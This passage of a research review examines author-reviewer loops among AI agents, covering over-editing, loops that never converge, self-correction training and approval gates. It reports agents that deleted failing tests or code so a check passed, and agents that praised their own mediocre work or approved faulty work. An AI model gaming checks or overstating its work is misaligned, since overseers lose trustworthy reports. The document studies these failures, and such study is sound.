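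Zhu and colleagues found much the same with a 4-billion-parameter model. They scored a working repair at 0.1 minus its excess and a failed one at −0.2, so a working repair with an excess above 0.3 scored lower than a failed one. On kinds of bug that were not in the training data, the model repaired 78.2 per cent of programs with an average excess of only 0.050. A copy trained to imitate minimal fixes repaired 93.2 per cent of programs with familiar kinds of bug but only 45.8 per cent of those with new kinds.

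The reinforcement-trained model also made smaller edits when trying to fix real bugs in Java programs, though it repaired only 7 per cent of them, about as many as before the training. In all of these experiments the models had to find and fix a bug, so the results do not show whether the training would limit the edits of an author responding to a list of review findings.

### Patches to real projects

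Planted bugs in short functions make over-editing easy to measure, but they may exaggerate it. Goel and colleagues examined 7,660 successful patches by 18 models. Most of the patches were for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks from real Python projects. They removed one block of changes at a time, reran the tests, and counted the block as unneeded if the tests still passed.

The median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the human developer, but 61 per cent of the extra edits were tests and 13 per cent were documentation, which a reviewer may welcome. On average, 11 per cent of the blocks of code in a model's patch were unneeded, compared with about 14 per cent for developers. But when Goel and colleagues also counted a block as needed if it reproduced behaviour in the developer's patch, a rule that favours developers, the models came out 4.5 points worse.

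This is good evidence against assuming that a long patch is a bad one. It is weaker evidence about author-reviewer loops, because the agents were solving a task, not responding to a review. Goel and colleagues also studied only patches that passed the tests, so their sample excludes damage like Sonnet's to the colour parser. They found that code written while revising a fix was unneeded slightly more often than code from the first attempt (29 against 25 per cent), but few agents revised their fixes.

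Removing the unneeded code afterwards was difficult. When the models audited their own patches, they found 36 per cent of it, and about a third of the code they flagged was needed. An automatic method that removed code whenever the visible tests still passed without it found 67 per cent, but 11 per cent of the patches it trimmed no longer solved the task.

### New material for the next review

Over-editing can also keep a loop running, because each extra line gives the reviewer more to criticise. In the system Qiu and Gill (2026) built in *Adversarial Review*, each edited version gets a fresh review, and the work passes only when the reviewer and a second critic immediately agree that it has no flaws. In such a system, changing 113 lines when four would do makes another list of findings much more likely.

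Some of the reviewer's new findings will be true. Goel and colleagues found that 89 per cent of the unneeded blocks they probed changed what the program did, for example by raising an error on inputs close to the intended ones. A reviewer could fairly object to such a change, as the reviewer did in round three of the invented example. The extra code also makes it harder to limit later edits to what is needed, since precision in *Precise Debugging Benchmark* fell as programs grew longer.

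Agents often break their own earlier additions. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) gave them chains of requests to change the same software. In 1,251 cases an agent's change made a previously passing test fail. In 1,111 of these, the test was for a feature the agent had built itself for an earlier request in the chain, in a conversation it could no longer see. These were requests for new work, but an author revising its own additions in a fresh session also can't see the conversation in which it made them.

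The size of each edit could determine whether the list of findings shrinks or grows. Suppose, using invented figures, that a reviewer reports one finding for every 30 changed lines. An author that changes 10 lines per finding creates a third of a new finding each time, on average, so an initial list of 10 leads to about 15 findings in total and then runs out. An author that changes 40 lines per finding creates one and a third new findings each time, so the list grows from 10 to about 13, 18 and 24 in the next three rounds. The calculation leaves out findings about unchanged code, which a reviewer can raise in any round, so even an author that makes only minimal edits may never receive an empty list.

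## The case that loops fail to end for lack of memory and arbitration

A loop can keep going even if every finding is true and the author changes only what the findings call for. The fifth explanation is that the loop has no memory of earlier decisions and no one with the authority to settle disputes. Human teams usually have some of both. A colleague tends to remember what they asked for last week, and a lead developer can end an argument about how to make a change.

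### A bypass that every reviewer saw

Contrast Security's *When AI Reviewers Cannot Agree* describes a run in which several reviewers saw the same fault but the loop still didn't fix it. The company, which sells software security tools, asked an implementer agent for a safer way to change the email address on a user's account. The new address would take effect only after the user entered their password and then presented a token from a message sent to the old address.

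The implementer built all of this correctly but left an older route in place, `PUT /api/user`, which let a program immediately change any part of a user's record, including the email address. Anyone who used the old route could skip the new check.

In round one, the security reviewer reported this bypass as the only finding serious enough to block the release. The implementer made the old route reject every request that contained an email field. This broke existing programs, which routinely sent back the whole user record, including the email, when changing something else.

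In round two, the implementer repaired that damage, and the bypass was open again. The reviewers for security, access control, architecture and code quality now all reported it, and there were seven blocking findings. Round three didn't close the bypass either. The loop reached its cap after about half an hour with 37 findings outstanding, 7 of them blocking.

The reviewers agreed about the fault but worded the remedy differently. One wanted the code to "reject" email changes on the old route, another to "strip" the email from the request, and a third to "ignore" it. The implementer received these as separate items in a flat list. Contrast Security concludes that the implementer could not satisfy all three in one revision.

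The demands seem less incompatible than that. Stripping the address and ignoring it have the same effect for the program that sends the request, because the rest of the update goes through and the address doesn't change. Either would have closed the bypass without breaking existing programs, as would rejecting only requests that contained a *different* address. Anyone with the authority to pick one remedy and drop the others could have settled the matter quickly, which supports the argument about arbitration. A more capable implementer might also have seen that the three demands had the same purpose.

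Contrast Security offers a second cause. The old route and the new check had to work together, and an agent that revises one file at a time can easily lose track of that connection.

This is a single run reported by a vendor. Contrast Security calls it controlled but describes no comparison in which the reviewers all used the same wording, so the wording may not have been the cause. The company also says that most of its runs converge cleanly, but gives no number. *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026), a project to translate mathematics into a language a computer can check, reports that its cycles of review and repair typically converged in two or three rounds.

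### Fixes that create new faults

The first fix in the email run corrected one flaw and introduced another. This can happen even when reviewers don't disagree. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of methods for improving generated code, cites one study in which 5 per cent of iterations introduced a new security vulnerability. In another, a system that repaired Terraform files, which describe servers and networks, in response to an automatic checker made security worse in 3.3 per cent of scenarios on a strict count and 13.8 per cent on a broad one.

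If each iteration has a 5 per cent chance of adding a vulnerability, independently of the others, ten iterations have about a 40 per cent chance of adding at least one. A loop can still end after this happens, because a later round may catch the new fault. In *Self-Refining Topology Optimization via an LLM-Based Multi-Agent Framework* (2026), a reviewer suggested a correction that caused a new error in an engineering program. The program failed when the system ran it, the next iteration caught the error, and the loop eventually produced a working version.

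That loop had outside evidence in every round, and its target, a program that runs, stayed the same. The email loop had to keep the old route open to ordinary updates and closed to changes of address, and each of its first two revisions met one requirement but violated the other. A record of why round one had blocked the email field might have helped the implementer repair the other programs without removing the protection. New faults cause endless revision mainly when they undo earlier repairs, as they did here, or appear as fast as the author can fix them.

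### Settled matters that return

The model writing the work can also lose track of earlier fixes. AIDE, a coding agent that explores a branching tree of programs, fixed an error caused by a missing software library, xgboost. Several versions later, while fixing a different program, it tried to use xgboost again. *Illuminating LLM Coding Agents* (2025) traces this to the debugging prompt, which contained only the faulty program, with no record of earlier debugging.

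Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Static to Dynamic*, tested how well reviewers keep track of old findings. Their benchmark, MCR-Bench, contains 2,269 code-review tasks from public GitHub projects in five programming languages. People wrote the code and the review comments. The reviews last 2 to 10 rounds and average 3.8. In each round, every defect is labelled new, open, resolved or reopened. A language model proposed the labels, and experienced developers checked them.

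Seven models received the code changes for a given round and the discussion so far, and had to identify the defects and the state of each. The table shows their F1 scores for finding defects. F1 combines the share of reported defects that are real with the share of real defects that the model reports, and a perfect score is 1.

| Model | Round 2 | Round 5 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.29 |
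| GPT-5.2 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.33 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Qwen3 Max | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.44 |

Six of the seven models scored lower in round 10 than in round 2. But four of them have the same score in round 10, which suggests that very few reviews last that long. About 85 per cent of the tasks have three to five rounds. By round 5, where there is more data, Claude and Gemini had lost about a tenth of a point, while most of the others had barely changed. Changes that need many rounds of review are probably also harder to review, so a long history may not be the only reason for the decline.

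The kinds of mistake are better evidence about memory. Sometimes a model found a real defect but gave it the wrong state. In more than half of these errors, the model treated a resolved defect as unresolved, calling it new in 38.3 per cent of them and open in another 18.2 per cent.

Zheng and colleagues also had four programmers sort the models' false reports and missed defects by cause. The largest group of false reports (32.5 per cent) concerned defects that the developer had already fixed. Another 27.8 per cent were optional suggestions or speculation that the model presented as defects. The largest group of missed defects (25.1 per cent) were still open from earlier rounds, but the model had stopped mentioning them.

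A reviewer that forgets a finding was resolved and raises it again would prolong the loop, while one that forgets an open finding might end it too soon.

The models made these mistakes with the earlier discussion in their input, so a missing record can't be the whole explanation. A list that marks each finding as open or closed might be easier to use than a long transcript. The evidence also comes from reviews between people, and some of the models, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, are the smaller and cheaper members of their families.

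### A fresh list every round

A reviewer that never repeats a finding can still keep a loop going if each review raises different complaints from a long list of possible ones. In an invented example, a large draft has 20 real faults, the reviewer has a 20 per cent chance of noticing each remaining fault in each review, and the author fixes everything reported without introducing new faults. The first four reviews report, on average, 4, 3.2, 2.6 and 2.0 faults, which leaves about eight of the original 20. A fifth review would find nothing only about one time in five.

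This loop would eventually end because the list of faults is finite, but requests about taste can continue indefinitely, since a reviewer can ask for more detail in one round and a shorter text in the next.

Qiu and Gill require the reviewer and critic to agree immediately, which makes a loop even harder to end. Suppose the reviewer reports a flaw, the critic shows that it isn't one, and the two agree on a review with no flaws. The draft still doesn't pass and needs another round. Qiu and Gill argue that work isn't ready if a reviewer had to think twice about it, but the reviewer may have hesitated for reasons unrelated to the quality of the work.

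The tensor-network project took the opposite approach when agents proposed changes to its code. An automated reviewer commented on a change, and a repair agent worked through the comments. The revised version didn't trigger a new review, because that risked an endless loop. The process stopped when no unresolved comments remained, or after five iterations. The repair agent was much more likely to resolve every comment this way, but the reviewer didn't comment on any new faults that the repairs introduced.

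Late reviews can also find serious defects. *Iterative Audit Convergence in LLM-Managed Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes repeated audits of the written specifications for a group of agents. The audits did not find the most consequential defect until round eight. One agent's output contained a field called `priority_score`, but the next agent expected `fix_priority`. Nobody could have found this by reading either file alone. A single review of all the files together might have found it sooner, but the case study did not include one.

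### Tasks that no revision can finish

Sometimes the fault lies outside the work the author can change. *CUA-GYM* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses a loop to create practice tasks for models that operate a computer. An agent called the Generator writes scripts that set up two copies of a computer, one as it should be before the task and one with the task complete. Another agent, the Discriminator, writes a program to score the result. It can read the task and inspect both computers but can't see the Generator's scripts.

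The loop accepts a task when five conditions hold:

- the script for the starting computer runs without error;
- the script for the finished computer does too;
- the scoring program gives the finished computer a score of 1;
- it gives the starting computer a score of 0;
- a scan finds no forbidden shortcut in the scoring program, such as points for a file that merely exists.

After a failed round, the Generator gets a written review and revises its scripts. The system stops working on a task after five failed rounds. Wang and colleagues chose not to raise this limit because, in their experience, most of the tasks that still fail have ambiguous instructions or impossible specifications, which more rewriting of the scripts would not fix. They give no counts to support this claim about the remaining failures.

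These failures occur even though the loop has plenty of outside evidence, since the system runs the scripts in every round. Better memory would not solve the problem either. Someone needs the authority to change or drop the task, and neither the author nor the reviewer has it.

Passing all five conditions doesn't prove that a task is sound. Later filters removed about 4,400 (12 per cent) of the tasks that the loop had accepted. Some were unclear or faulty, some were too hard for a strong model to solve, and others were trivial.

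In another system, agents wrote and repaired automatic software tests. *Practical Limits of Autonomous Test Repair* (2026) reports that 3 of its 10 groups of test scenarios did not converge during the study. The worst case produced 113 failure reports in a row without a test that could run. Each report followed the maximum of 16 retries, for a total of about 1,800 retries.

The repair agent's only feedback was the result of running the test again. A test can fail because the software around it is unstable, so the agent could keep changing a test that was never at fault. A loop can also end because there is nothing left to criticise. One scenario in another group "converged" on its seventh retry, but only because the failing test case was deleted. *Beyond Passing Tests* mentions a similar case, in which models removed the code they were supposed to improve because an empty file got a perfect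 score for maintainability.

### How often agents fail to stop

A team led by Cemri and Pan (2025) drew up a taxonomy of failures in multi-agent systems, called MAST, and used a language model to apply it to 1,642 recorded runs of seven systems. Agents needlessly repeated completed steps in 15.7 per cent of the failures, didn't recognise the conditions for stopping in 12.4 per cent, and stopped too early in 6.2 per cent.

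These figures show that agents in many systems lose track of what they have done and when to finish, which makes the argument about memory more plausible. They don't measure how often review loops fail to converge. The systems did many kinds of work, mostly with models from 2024 and 2025, and an agent can repeat a step without a reviewer asking.

Repetition isn't always a sign of failure either. Jha, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Think Locally, Explain Globally*, applied the same taxonomy to agents that diagnose faults in computer systems and found that repeated steps were common in both successful and failed runs. An author-reviewer loop repeats by design, because every round returns to the same piece of work.

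The category for missed stopping conditions is also an awkward fit, because it describes an agent that carries on when it should have known to stop. In the email run, the loop followed its stopping rule exactly, but the reviewers were still reporting findings when it reached the cap.

### Signals that a loop is not converging

A loop that stops at its cap can look just like one that stopped because the work was finished. Contrast Security therefore proposes recording, after each round, the number of blocking findings and any finding that appears in two consecutive rounds. If the number has not fallen since the previous round, it recommends that a person take over.

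Both signals would have worked in the email run. The number of blocking findings rose from one to seven and stayed there, and the bypass appeared in the first and second reviews. A person could have taken over after the second review instead of finding 37 open items at the end.

A rising count can also be a false alarm. In the case study of repeated audits, rounds three and five found more issues than round two. The researchers attributed this to progress, since earlier fixes had exposed faults that other faults had hidden, and the audits had grown broader. Adding reviewers can also raise the count. In the email run, part of the increase from one to seven came from several reviewers reporting the same bypass, so counting distinct faults would be more reliable.

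Chance also matters when the numbers are small. In the invented draft with 20 faults, the author makes steady progress and the average number of findings falls every round, but the second review still reports at least as many faults as the first about 45 per cent of the time. A rule that requires a strict fall would call in a person in those cases, even though the loop was working. Contrast Security considers an unnecessary call a small problem compared with releasing code that has a known security hole. That is reasonable for passwords and email addresses, but less so for the wording of a help page.

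A falling count can be just as misleading. It falls when the reviewer forgets an open defect, and it reaches zero when an agent deletes whatever was failing.

The other signal requires someone or something to decide whether two findings are the same. "Reject the email field" and "strip the email field" describe one fault in different words, so a program that compares the text might treat them as two. The signal also misses complaints that alternate. In the invented example of the averaging function, the reviewer objected first to the crash on an empty list and later to the fix for it, and could then have gone back to the crash. No finding would have appeared twice in a row. The count would have caught the problem if the reviewer had marked every finding as blocking, because it would have stayed at one in every round.

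Even a correct match doesn't show whether the author failed to fix the problem or the reviewer raised it again after it was resolved, as the models in MCR-Bench often did. Someone has to check the work itself to find out.

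## Do newer and specially trained models avoid the damage?

Many of the clearest losses so far came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, often with prompts that hinted at a mistake. Better models with better prompts may no longer change right answers to wrong ones. In Imbue's experiments, for example, Claude Opus made smaller edits than the weaker Sonnet. If the damage instead comes from revising without outside evidence, a stronger model might do less of it but would still do some.

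Training blurs this distinction because developers can use outside evidence, such as an answer key, to reward good revisions during training. The model may then revise well without a key.

### Why copying corrections is not enough

In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained Gemini 1.5 Flash to correct its own mathematics. They tested it on 500 competition problems from the MATH dataset. After each answer, they told the model that there might be an error and asked it to correct any error. Before training, revising its answers this way lowered the model's accuracy from 52.6 to 41.4 per cent.

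One remedy is to train the model on successful corrections, which Kumar and colleagues tried in two ways. STaR used records of the model turning its own wrong answers into right ones, while Pair-SFT paired a wrong answer with a right answer to the same problem. They then repeated both with added examples in which a right answer stayed right. The table also includes their own method, SCoRe. The table's last two columns give the share of right first answers that became wrong and the share of wrong first answers that became right.

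| Training | First attempt right | Second attempt right | Right answers spoiled | Wrong answers repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 30.0% | 9.7% |
| STaR | 55.4% | 41.2% | 35.4% | 12.1% |
| STaR, with right answers kept | 53.6% | 54.0% | 4.1% | 5.6% |
| Pair-SFT | 52.4% | 54.2% | 6.9% | 11.3% |
| Pair-SFT, with right answers kept | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 2.3% | 14.5% |

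The second version of Pair-SFT didn't make any correct answers wrong or fix any wrong ones. Kumar and colleagues call this "behaviour collapse", in which the model learns to give its best answer first and then change it little or not at all.

Another weakness of copying is that the examples contain the mistakes of the model that produced them, and training changes which mistakes a model makes. During Pair-SFT training, the model got better at correcting a fixed set of old answers but worse at correcting its own new ones.

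### Two stages and a bonus

Reinforcement learning avoids the mismatch because the model practises on its own current answers. It doesn't prevent collapse, since a model can earn full reward on the training problems by answering correctly the first time and then repeating that answer. When Kumar and colleagues tried ordinary reinforcement learning, the model's first and second answers both improved, but the second did not improve on the first by any more than before.

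SCoRe therefore trains in two stages. The first stage rewards correct second attempts and penalises the model if its first attempts drift away from those of the untrained model. The model can then raise its reward only by learning to revise. The second stage rewards both attempts and adds a bonus to the second:

```
bonus = α × (second score − first score)
```

A right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, and α is a positive number, ideally above 1. If α is 2, the bonus is 2 for correcting a wrong answer, −2 for making a right answer wrong, and 0 otherwise.

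This reward gives the model an incentive to get its first answer wrong. With α at 2, a wrong answer followed by a right one earns 3 in total, while two right answers earn 2. The results show little sign of this happening. First-attempt accuracy rose on MATH and, in a separate programming experiment, fell only from 53.7 to 52.4 per cent.

In that programming experiment, Gemini 1.0 Pro was trained on one set of exercises and tested on another, HumanEval. The share of right answers it made wrong fell from 9.1 to 5.7 per cent, and the share of wrong answers it corrected rose from 17.1 to 31.9 per cent.

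Training accounts for only part of the drop on MATH from 30.0 to 2.3 per cent, because much of the original damage came from the prompt. With Self-Refine's prompts, the same untrained model changed only about 8 per cent of its right answers to wrong ones. SCoRe still spoiled a smaller share, and it repaired about twice as many wrong answers.

SCoRe also did well in the equal-compute comparison that Huang and colleagues had called for. Majority voting over 32 solutions per problem gained 7.4 points, while sampling 16 solutions and revising each once before the vote gained 10.5. But Kumar and colleagues trained the model for only one revision, and they warn that later rounds may work less well. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) describes later methods, including training on solutions with faulty steps inserted and training a model to alternate between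 solving and checking.

### A model that can approve its own answer

In *Double-Checker*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models to judge an answer and stop if it was right. They started with two open models, of 7 and 32 billion parameters, that write long chains of reasoning and often reconsider a step along the way. Before this training, the habit did not carry over to reviewing finished answers. When asked for a critique, the smaller model never gave an informative one, and the larger did in 8.5 per cent of cases.

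The training set had only 1,730 examples, some of them ordinary solutions without a critique. For the rest, a stronger model answered a problem, was told whether its answer was right, and then wrote a critique. If the answer was wrong, the stronger model also revised it, and Xu and colleagues kept the example only if the revision was right. If the answer was right, the stronger model confirmed it. Xu and colleagues thus used the answer key to teach the model being trained both when to revise and when to stop.

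In use, each critique ends with a verdict. If the verdict is "correct", the loop returns the existing answer unchanged, so a right answer is preserved whenever the critique labels it correct. Otherwise the loop continues for up to three rounds with the small model or one with the large model.

On 30 problems from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, the small model scored 57.3 per cent without revision, 62.7 after one round and about 66.5 by the third. The large model's score rose from 77.7 to 79.8 after one round and did not improve with further rounds. Xu and colleagues do not count how many correct answers revision made wrong, so these net gains could hide some losses.

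The gains on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, are harder to interpret. The small model's score rose from 33.3 to 43.4 per cent in one round, but before any training it was only 20.7 per cent. That is below the 25 per cent or so expected from guessing among four options, which suggests that the marking program could not read many of the answers.

### Repairs to the format

A response that breaks off before its final answer counts as wrong. If the revision then clearly states the correct answer, it counts as a repair, even if the model had already reached that answer the first time. Likewise, if the first response is correct and the revision breaks off, the result can look like damage even if the model's answer didn't change.

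Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, separated these cases from real changes of answer in open models of 0.8 to 12 billion parameters. In the 12 combinations of model and task where unreadable first answers were common, changes in readability affected accuracy more than changes of answer did. Revision could appear harmful with one prompt and helpful with another, and nearly all of the difference came from format.

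As a check, Chen and colleagues made the models state a readable answer from reasoning they had already written. This removed a median of 71 per cent of the difference between the apparent effect of revision and the effect of real changes. In a smaller experiment with two much larger models, Tencent's Hy3 and Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Ultra-550B, revision seemed to change accuracy by as much as 27.5 points, but the net effect was zero in all five tests where both answers were readable. The older studies of damage may contain similar errors.

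### Repairs and losses at each depth

Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *Refining Over Resampling*, used no special training. They had each of four small open models answer every mathematics problem eight times and revise each answer through four rounds, then took a majority vote among that model's revised answers. Averaged over five benchmarks, this vote beat a vote among eight unrevised answers for every model.

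The largest gain was on MATH, where Qwen2.5-1.5B rose from 29.4 to 58.0 per cent. It reached 55.6 without the critique step, so criticism accounted for only 2.4 points. Each of the eight answers also takes 13 calls to the model instead of one, and Bilal and colleagues did not compare the method with a vote among as many unrevised answers as the same amount of computation would produce.

They counted the answers repaired and spoiled in each round and plotted the counts as curves, without giving exact figures. For the voted answer, repairs continued through the rounds and spoiled answers stayed limited. For individual answers, more were spoiled than repaired in some rounds with some models. Much of this damage did not show up in the voted answer. In one geometry problem, an attempt was right after the second and third rounds but changed to 112 degrees in the fourth, and the reviewer missed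 the error. The vote was still right because five of the other seven attempts gave the correct answer, 28 degrees.

Counting final answers can also miss damage to the reasoning. The triangle in that problem has AB equal to BC, so its angles at A and C are equal. One attempt set these angles equal in the first round. By the end of the second round, it had wrongly set the angles at B and C equal instead, but it still arrived at 28. Bilal and colleagues present this attempt as a successful correction.

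### Newer models on harder tasks

Stav and colleagues ran the better test of whether the damage is limited to early models. They had newer models revise their answers once at a temperature of zero. The low loss rates mentioned earlier are percentages of all questions, and some are much higher when calculated as percentages of the initially correct answers. In the table, SAT is a set of logic puzzles with easily checked solutions, BBEH is the multiple-choice part of a hard reasoning benchmark, and HLE consists of expert-level multiple-choice questions.

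| Model | SAT: spoiled | SAT: repaired | BBEH: spoiled | BBEH: repaired | HLE: spoiled | HLE: repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 6% | 50% | 35% | 12% | 63% | 10% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 74% | 38% | 20% | 77% | 12% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 1% | 68% | 8% | 11% | 63% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 1% | 58% | 23% | 27% | 52% | 19% |
| Gemini Pro (version 3, or 2.5 for HLE) | 0% | 100% | 3% | 25% | 27% | 16% |

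On HLE, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 17 of its 22 right answers to wrong ones, but its accuracy still rose from 11 to 13.5 per cent because it corrected 22 of its 178 wrong answers. Since it had so few right answers, many of them were probably lucky guesses, and a second guess would lose most of those. Its loss on BBEH is harder to explain this way, because it began with 35 per cent of its answers right.

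Leading wording in the review prompt can't fully explain the damage either. For the open-ended BBEH questions, the prompt told the model not to assume the answer was right or wrong, and to report an error only if it could identify one. Haiku still turned about 24 per cent of its right answers into wrong ones. The revision prompt may have contributed, since it asked for "a new, correct solution". But it also told the model to keep the original logic if the critique found no errors.

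Revision also tended to help more on questions whose answers were easier to check. Stav and colleagues had two other models rate 23 types of BBEH question by how easily someone could check an answer, and these ratings had a correlation of 0.65 with how much revision helped. On average, revision raised accuracy by 16.2 points on logic-grid puzzles and lowered it by 4.3 points on film recommendations.

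The damage persisted with GPT-4, but it varies greatly between newer models. The strongest model in the table lost very little on BBEH, and there is more than one possible reason.

### Three reasons for a smaller loss

A model may spoil fewer correct answers because it judges answers better, because it has become more reluctant to change anything, or because the questions are so easy that it gets few wrong and has little reason to doubt the rest.

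A model may spoil fewer correct answers because it has become better at choosing what to change, or only because it revises less often. Counting repaired answers as well as spoiled ones helps to distinguish the two, since discarding most revisions at random would reduce both by the same proportion. SCoRe cut the share of spoiled answers to about a thirteenth of its original level. If the model had only revised less often, repairs would have fallen from 9.7 per cent to less than 1 per cent. They rose to 14.5 per cent, so the model must have learned more than to make fewer revisions.

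Infrequent editing better explains why some of the models that Chen and colleagues tested did little damage. Those with 4 to 12 billion parameters hardly ever changed a readable answer, so they would look safe if we counted only spoiled answers. Haiku, by contrast, changed 98.7 per cent of its clues in the word game Codenames, and its average score fell from 0.990 to 0.889.

A model may also do well at revision because the questions are easy for it. Gemini 3 Pro repaired every wrong answer on the logic puzzles, but it had only seven to repair. On BBEH it began with 84 per cent right, so its right answers must include many questions that were easy for it. Haiku and DeepSeek V3.1 offer a fairer comparison on the open-ended questions, where they began with 29 and 35 per cent right respectively. DeepSeek spoiled 7 per cent of its right answers and repaired 22 per cent of its wrong ones, while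 Haiku spoiled 24 per cent and repaired 14 per cent. Reluctance to change answers cannot explain both differences, and the similar starting points make difficulty an unlikely cause. The remaining explanations are that DeepSeek is better at judging answers or at solving the problem a second time.

To separate those two, researchers would also have to count wrong answers that changed to other wrong answers, since a model can detect an error without being able to fix it. They could remove the effect of difficulty by giving every model the same mix of right and wrong answers to revise.

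Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, tested whether models correct errors planted in their solutions. Each model began a solution, another model altered a number, operation or phrase in it, and the first model continued as if it had written the error itself. On GSM8K, Llama 3.3 and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 both solved 96.4 per cent of problems with no planted error. With a planted error, Llama solved 43.1 per cent and R1 solved 89.3 per cent. This is good evidence that some newer models notice errors better. R1's high score without planted errors suggests that it was not rejecting sound steps wholesale. But the models were still in the middle of a solution, so the experiment did not test whether they would leave a finished, correct answer alone.

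### The newest models

As of early October 2026, no published study seems to report both the wrong answers corrected and the right answers spoiled when the frontier models released that autumn review work. The closest evidence comes from slightly older models and involves no review. *AhaPro* (Guo, Qin and colleagues, 2026) gave 11 models 400 rebus puzzles, which represent words through pictures and the arrangement of letters, and compared the first answer in a model's visible reasoning with the last.

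Claude Opus 4.8 changed 5.4 per cent of its right first answers to wrong ones and corrected 6.5 per cent of its wrong ones. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol spoiled no right answers and corrected 5.9 and 11.9 per cent of their wrong ones, respectively. The two zeros are weak evidence, because the published percentages imply that GPT-5.5 had only three right first answers and GPT-5.6 Sol only two. With none of three answers spoiled, the true rate could still be as high as 63 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Lowering that limit to 1 per cent would take about 300 right first answers with none spoiled.

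## Can a reviewer's approval be trusted to end the loop?

A falling count of findings suggests that a loop is making progress, but the loop still needs a rule for when to stop. Many loops stop when the reviewer approves the work. Approval alone is a poor basis for stopping, because a reviewer told to look for faults may never approve sound work, and a model asked whether its own work is finished tends to say yes too early.

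### Two opposite errors

Shrivastava's reviewer did not approve the answers for six rounds, although they had more or less settled. *The migration that was finished until a stranger looked* (2026), an essay about reviewing software, describes the same behaviour in practice. A reviewer with no limit keeps reporting findings "because finding things is its job", and eventually the findings concern the review process more than the product.

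In 2026, Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, ran into the opposite error, excessive leniency, while building a system in which one agent wrote applications and another judged them. Agents asked to evaluate their own work praised it confidently, even when a person could see that it was mediocre. This was worst for visual design, which has no test for correctness. A separate evaluator was still too lenient. In early runs, it found real faults, decided they were minor, and approved the work.

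Some models also stopped early for an unrelated reason. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work as it approached what it took to be its context limit. Opus 4.5 mostly did not do this.

The wording of the question matters because it suggests what a complete answer looks like. A reviewer can answer "Is this finished?" with just a yes, but has to name a fault to answer "What is wrong with this?" The reviewer's role also matters, because a model that judges its own work still has the reasons for all its choices in the conversation. Teaching slides from UT Austin describe agreement as "the easy continuation" in that situation and recommend giving the work to a fresh agent. This explanation is plausible, but the slides don't measure the effect.

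The question a reviewer is asked and the role it is given don't fully determine which error it makes, though. Anthropic's evaluator was a separate agent whose job was to find bugs, and it still approved too easily. Jin and Chen's models often rejected correct programs even when they only had to answer yes or no. The kind of work may explain part of the difference. A reviewer can read every line of a short exercise, but it can miss a fault in an application if it never opens the right screen. Anthropic's evaluator tended to test superficially. A developer therefore has to try a reviewer on both good and bad work to find out which error it makes.

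Anthropic found it much easier to make a separate evaluator sceptical than to make an author critical of its own work. An engineer read the evaluator's logs, looked for judgments that seemed wrong, and changed the prompt. After several rounds, the grading seemed reasonable, though the evaluator still missed bugs in features several steps deep. Anthropic doesn't report how much sound work the stricter evaluator rejected, so the tuning may have reduced false approvals partly by increasing false rejections.

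The two agents also defined "finished" before each stage of the work. The author proposed what it would build and how to check it, then negotiated with the evaluator until they agreed. For one stage, the level editor of a game-making program, they set 27 criteria. The evaluator then clicked through the running application as a user would. Its approval still depended on its judgment, but it was checking specific behaviour rather than general quality.

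Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal* describes a simpler arrangement in its coding agent, Claude Code. The user writes a completion condition, and a small, fast model checks after every turn whether the condition holds. Osmani's *Practical Loop Engineering* quotes Anthropic's explanation that the working model no longer has to decide what is "good enough" and perhaps stop too soon. The checking model can also end the loop if it judges the condition impossible to meet. A reviewer that can only approve or reject would keep rejecting a task that no revision could finish.

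### When approval never comes

Every approval gate needs a rule for work that the reviewer keeps rejecting. Honegumi RAG Assistant writes Python programs for Bayesian optimisation, a method of choosing which experiment to run next. A reviewer model approves each program or sends it back with feedback. *Source code for honegumi_rag_assistant.nodes.reviewer* shows that after two revisions, the gate approves the program "regardless of quality" to prevent an endless loop.

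The gate checks the number of revisions before it calls the reviewer, so the reviewer doesn't run after the second revision and the user receives an unreviewed version. The gate also approves the program if the review fails with an error. In both cases it adds a note saying what happened, but it hands over the program in the same way as one that the reviewer approved.

*SciDER* (Lin, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that automates scientific research and limits retries. A critic gives the output of each stage a verdict of PASS or REVISE. An expert can confirm the verdict on a web page, and when nobody is present a second agent checks the critic's claims against the project's files. The loop ends when the verdict is PASS or when an agent has used up its retries (two by default). Unlike the Honegumi gate, this one doesn't relabel rejected work as approved. But the limit is meant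 to stop "pathological reject cycles" from stalling the research, which suggests that later stages may receive work the critic last marked REVISE.

A third option is to hand the work to a person. Hoang, Matthiessen and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-Grounded Multi-Agent Architecture for Traceable, Risk-Aware Human-AI Decision Support in Manufacturing*, built a system called MAKA that advises engineers on machining titanium rotor blades, where a bad correction can mean scrapped parts and damaged tools. Its critic can accept a recommendation, ask for a revision or escalate to a person. Before it accepts, the recommendation must meet four conditions:

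- it answers the engineer's question;
- every number in it comes from a recorded calculation;
- every rule it relies on has a source in the system's database;
- the proposed adjustment is physically plausible and within safety limits.

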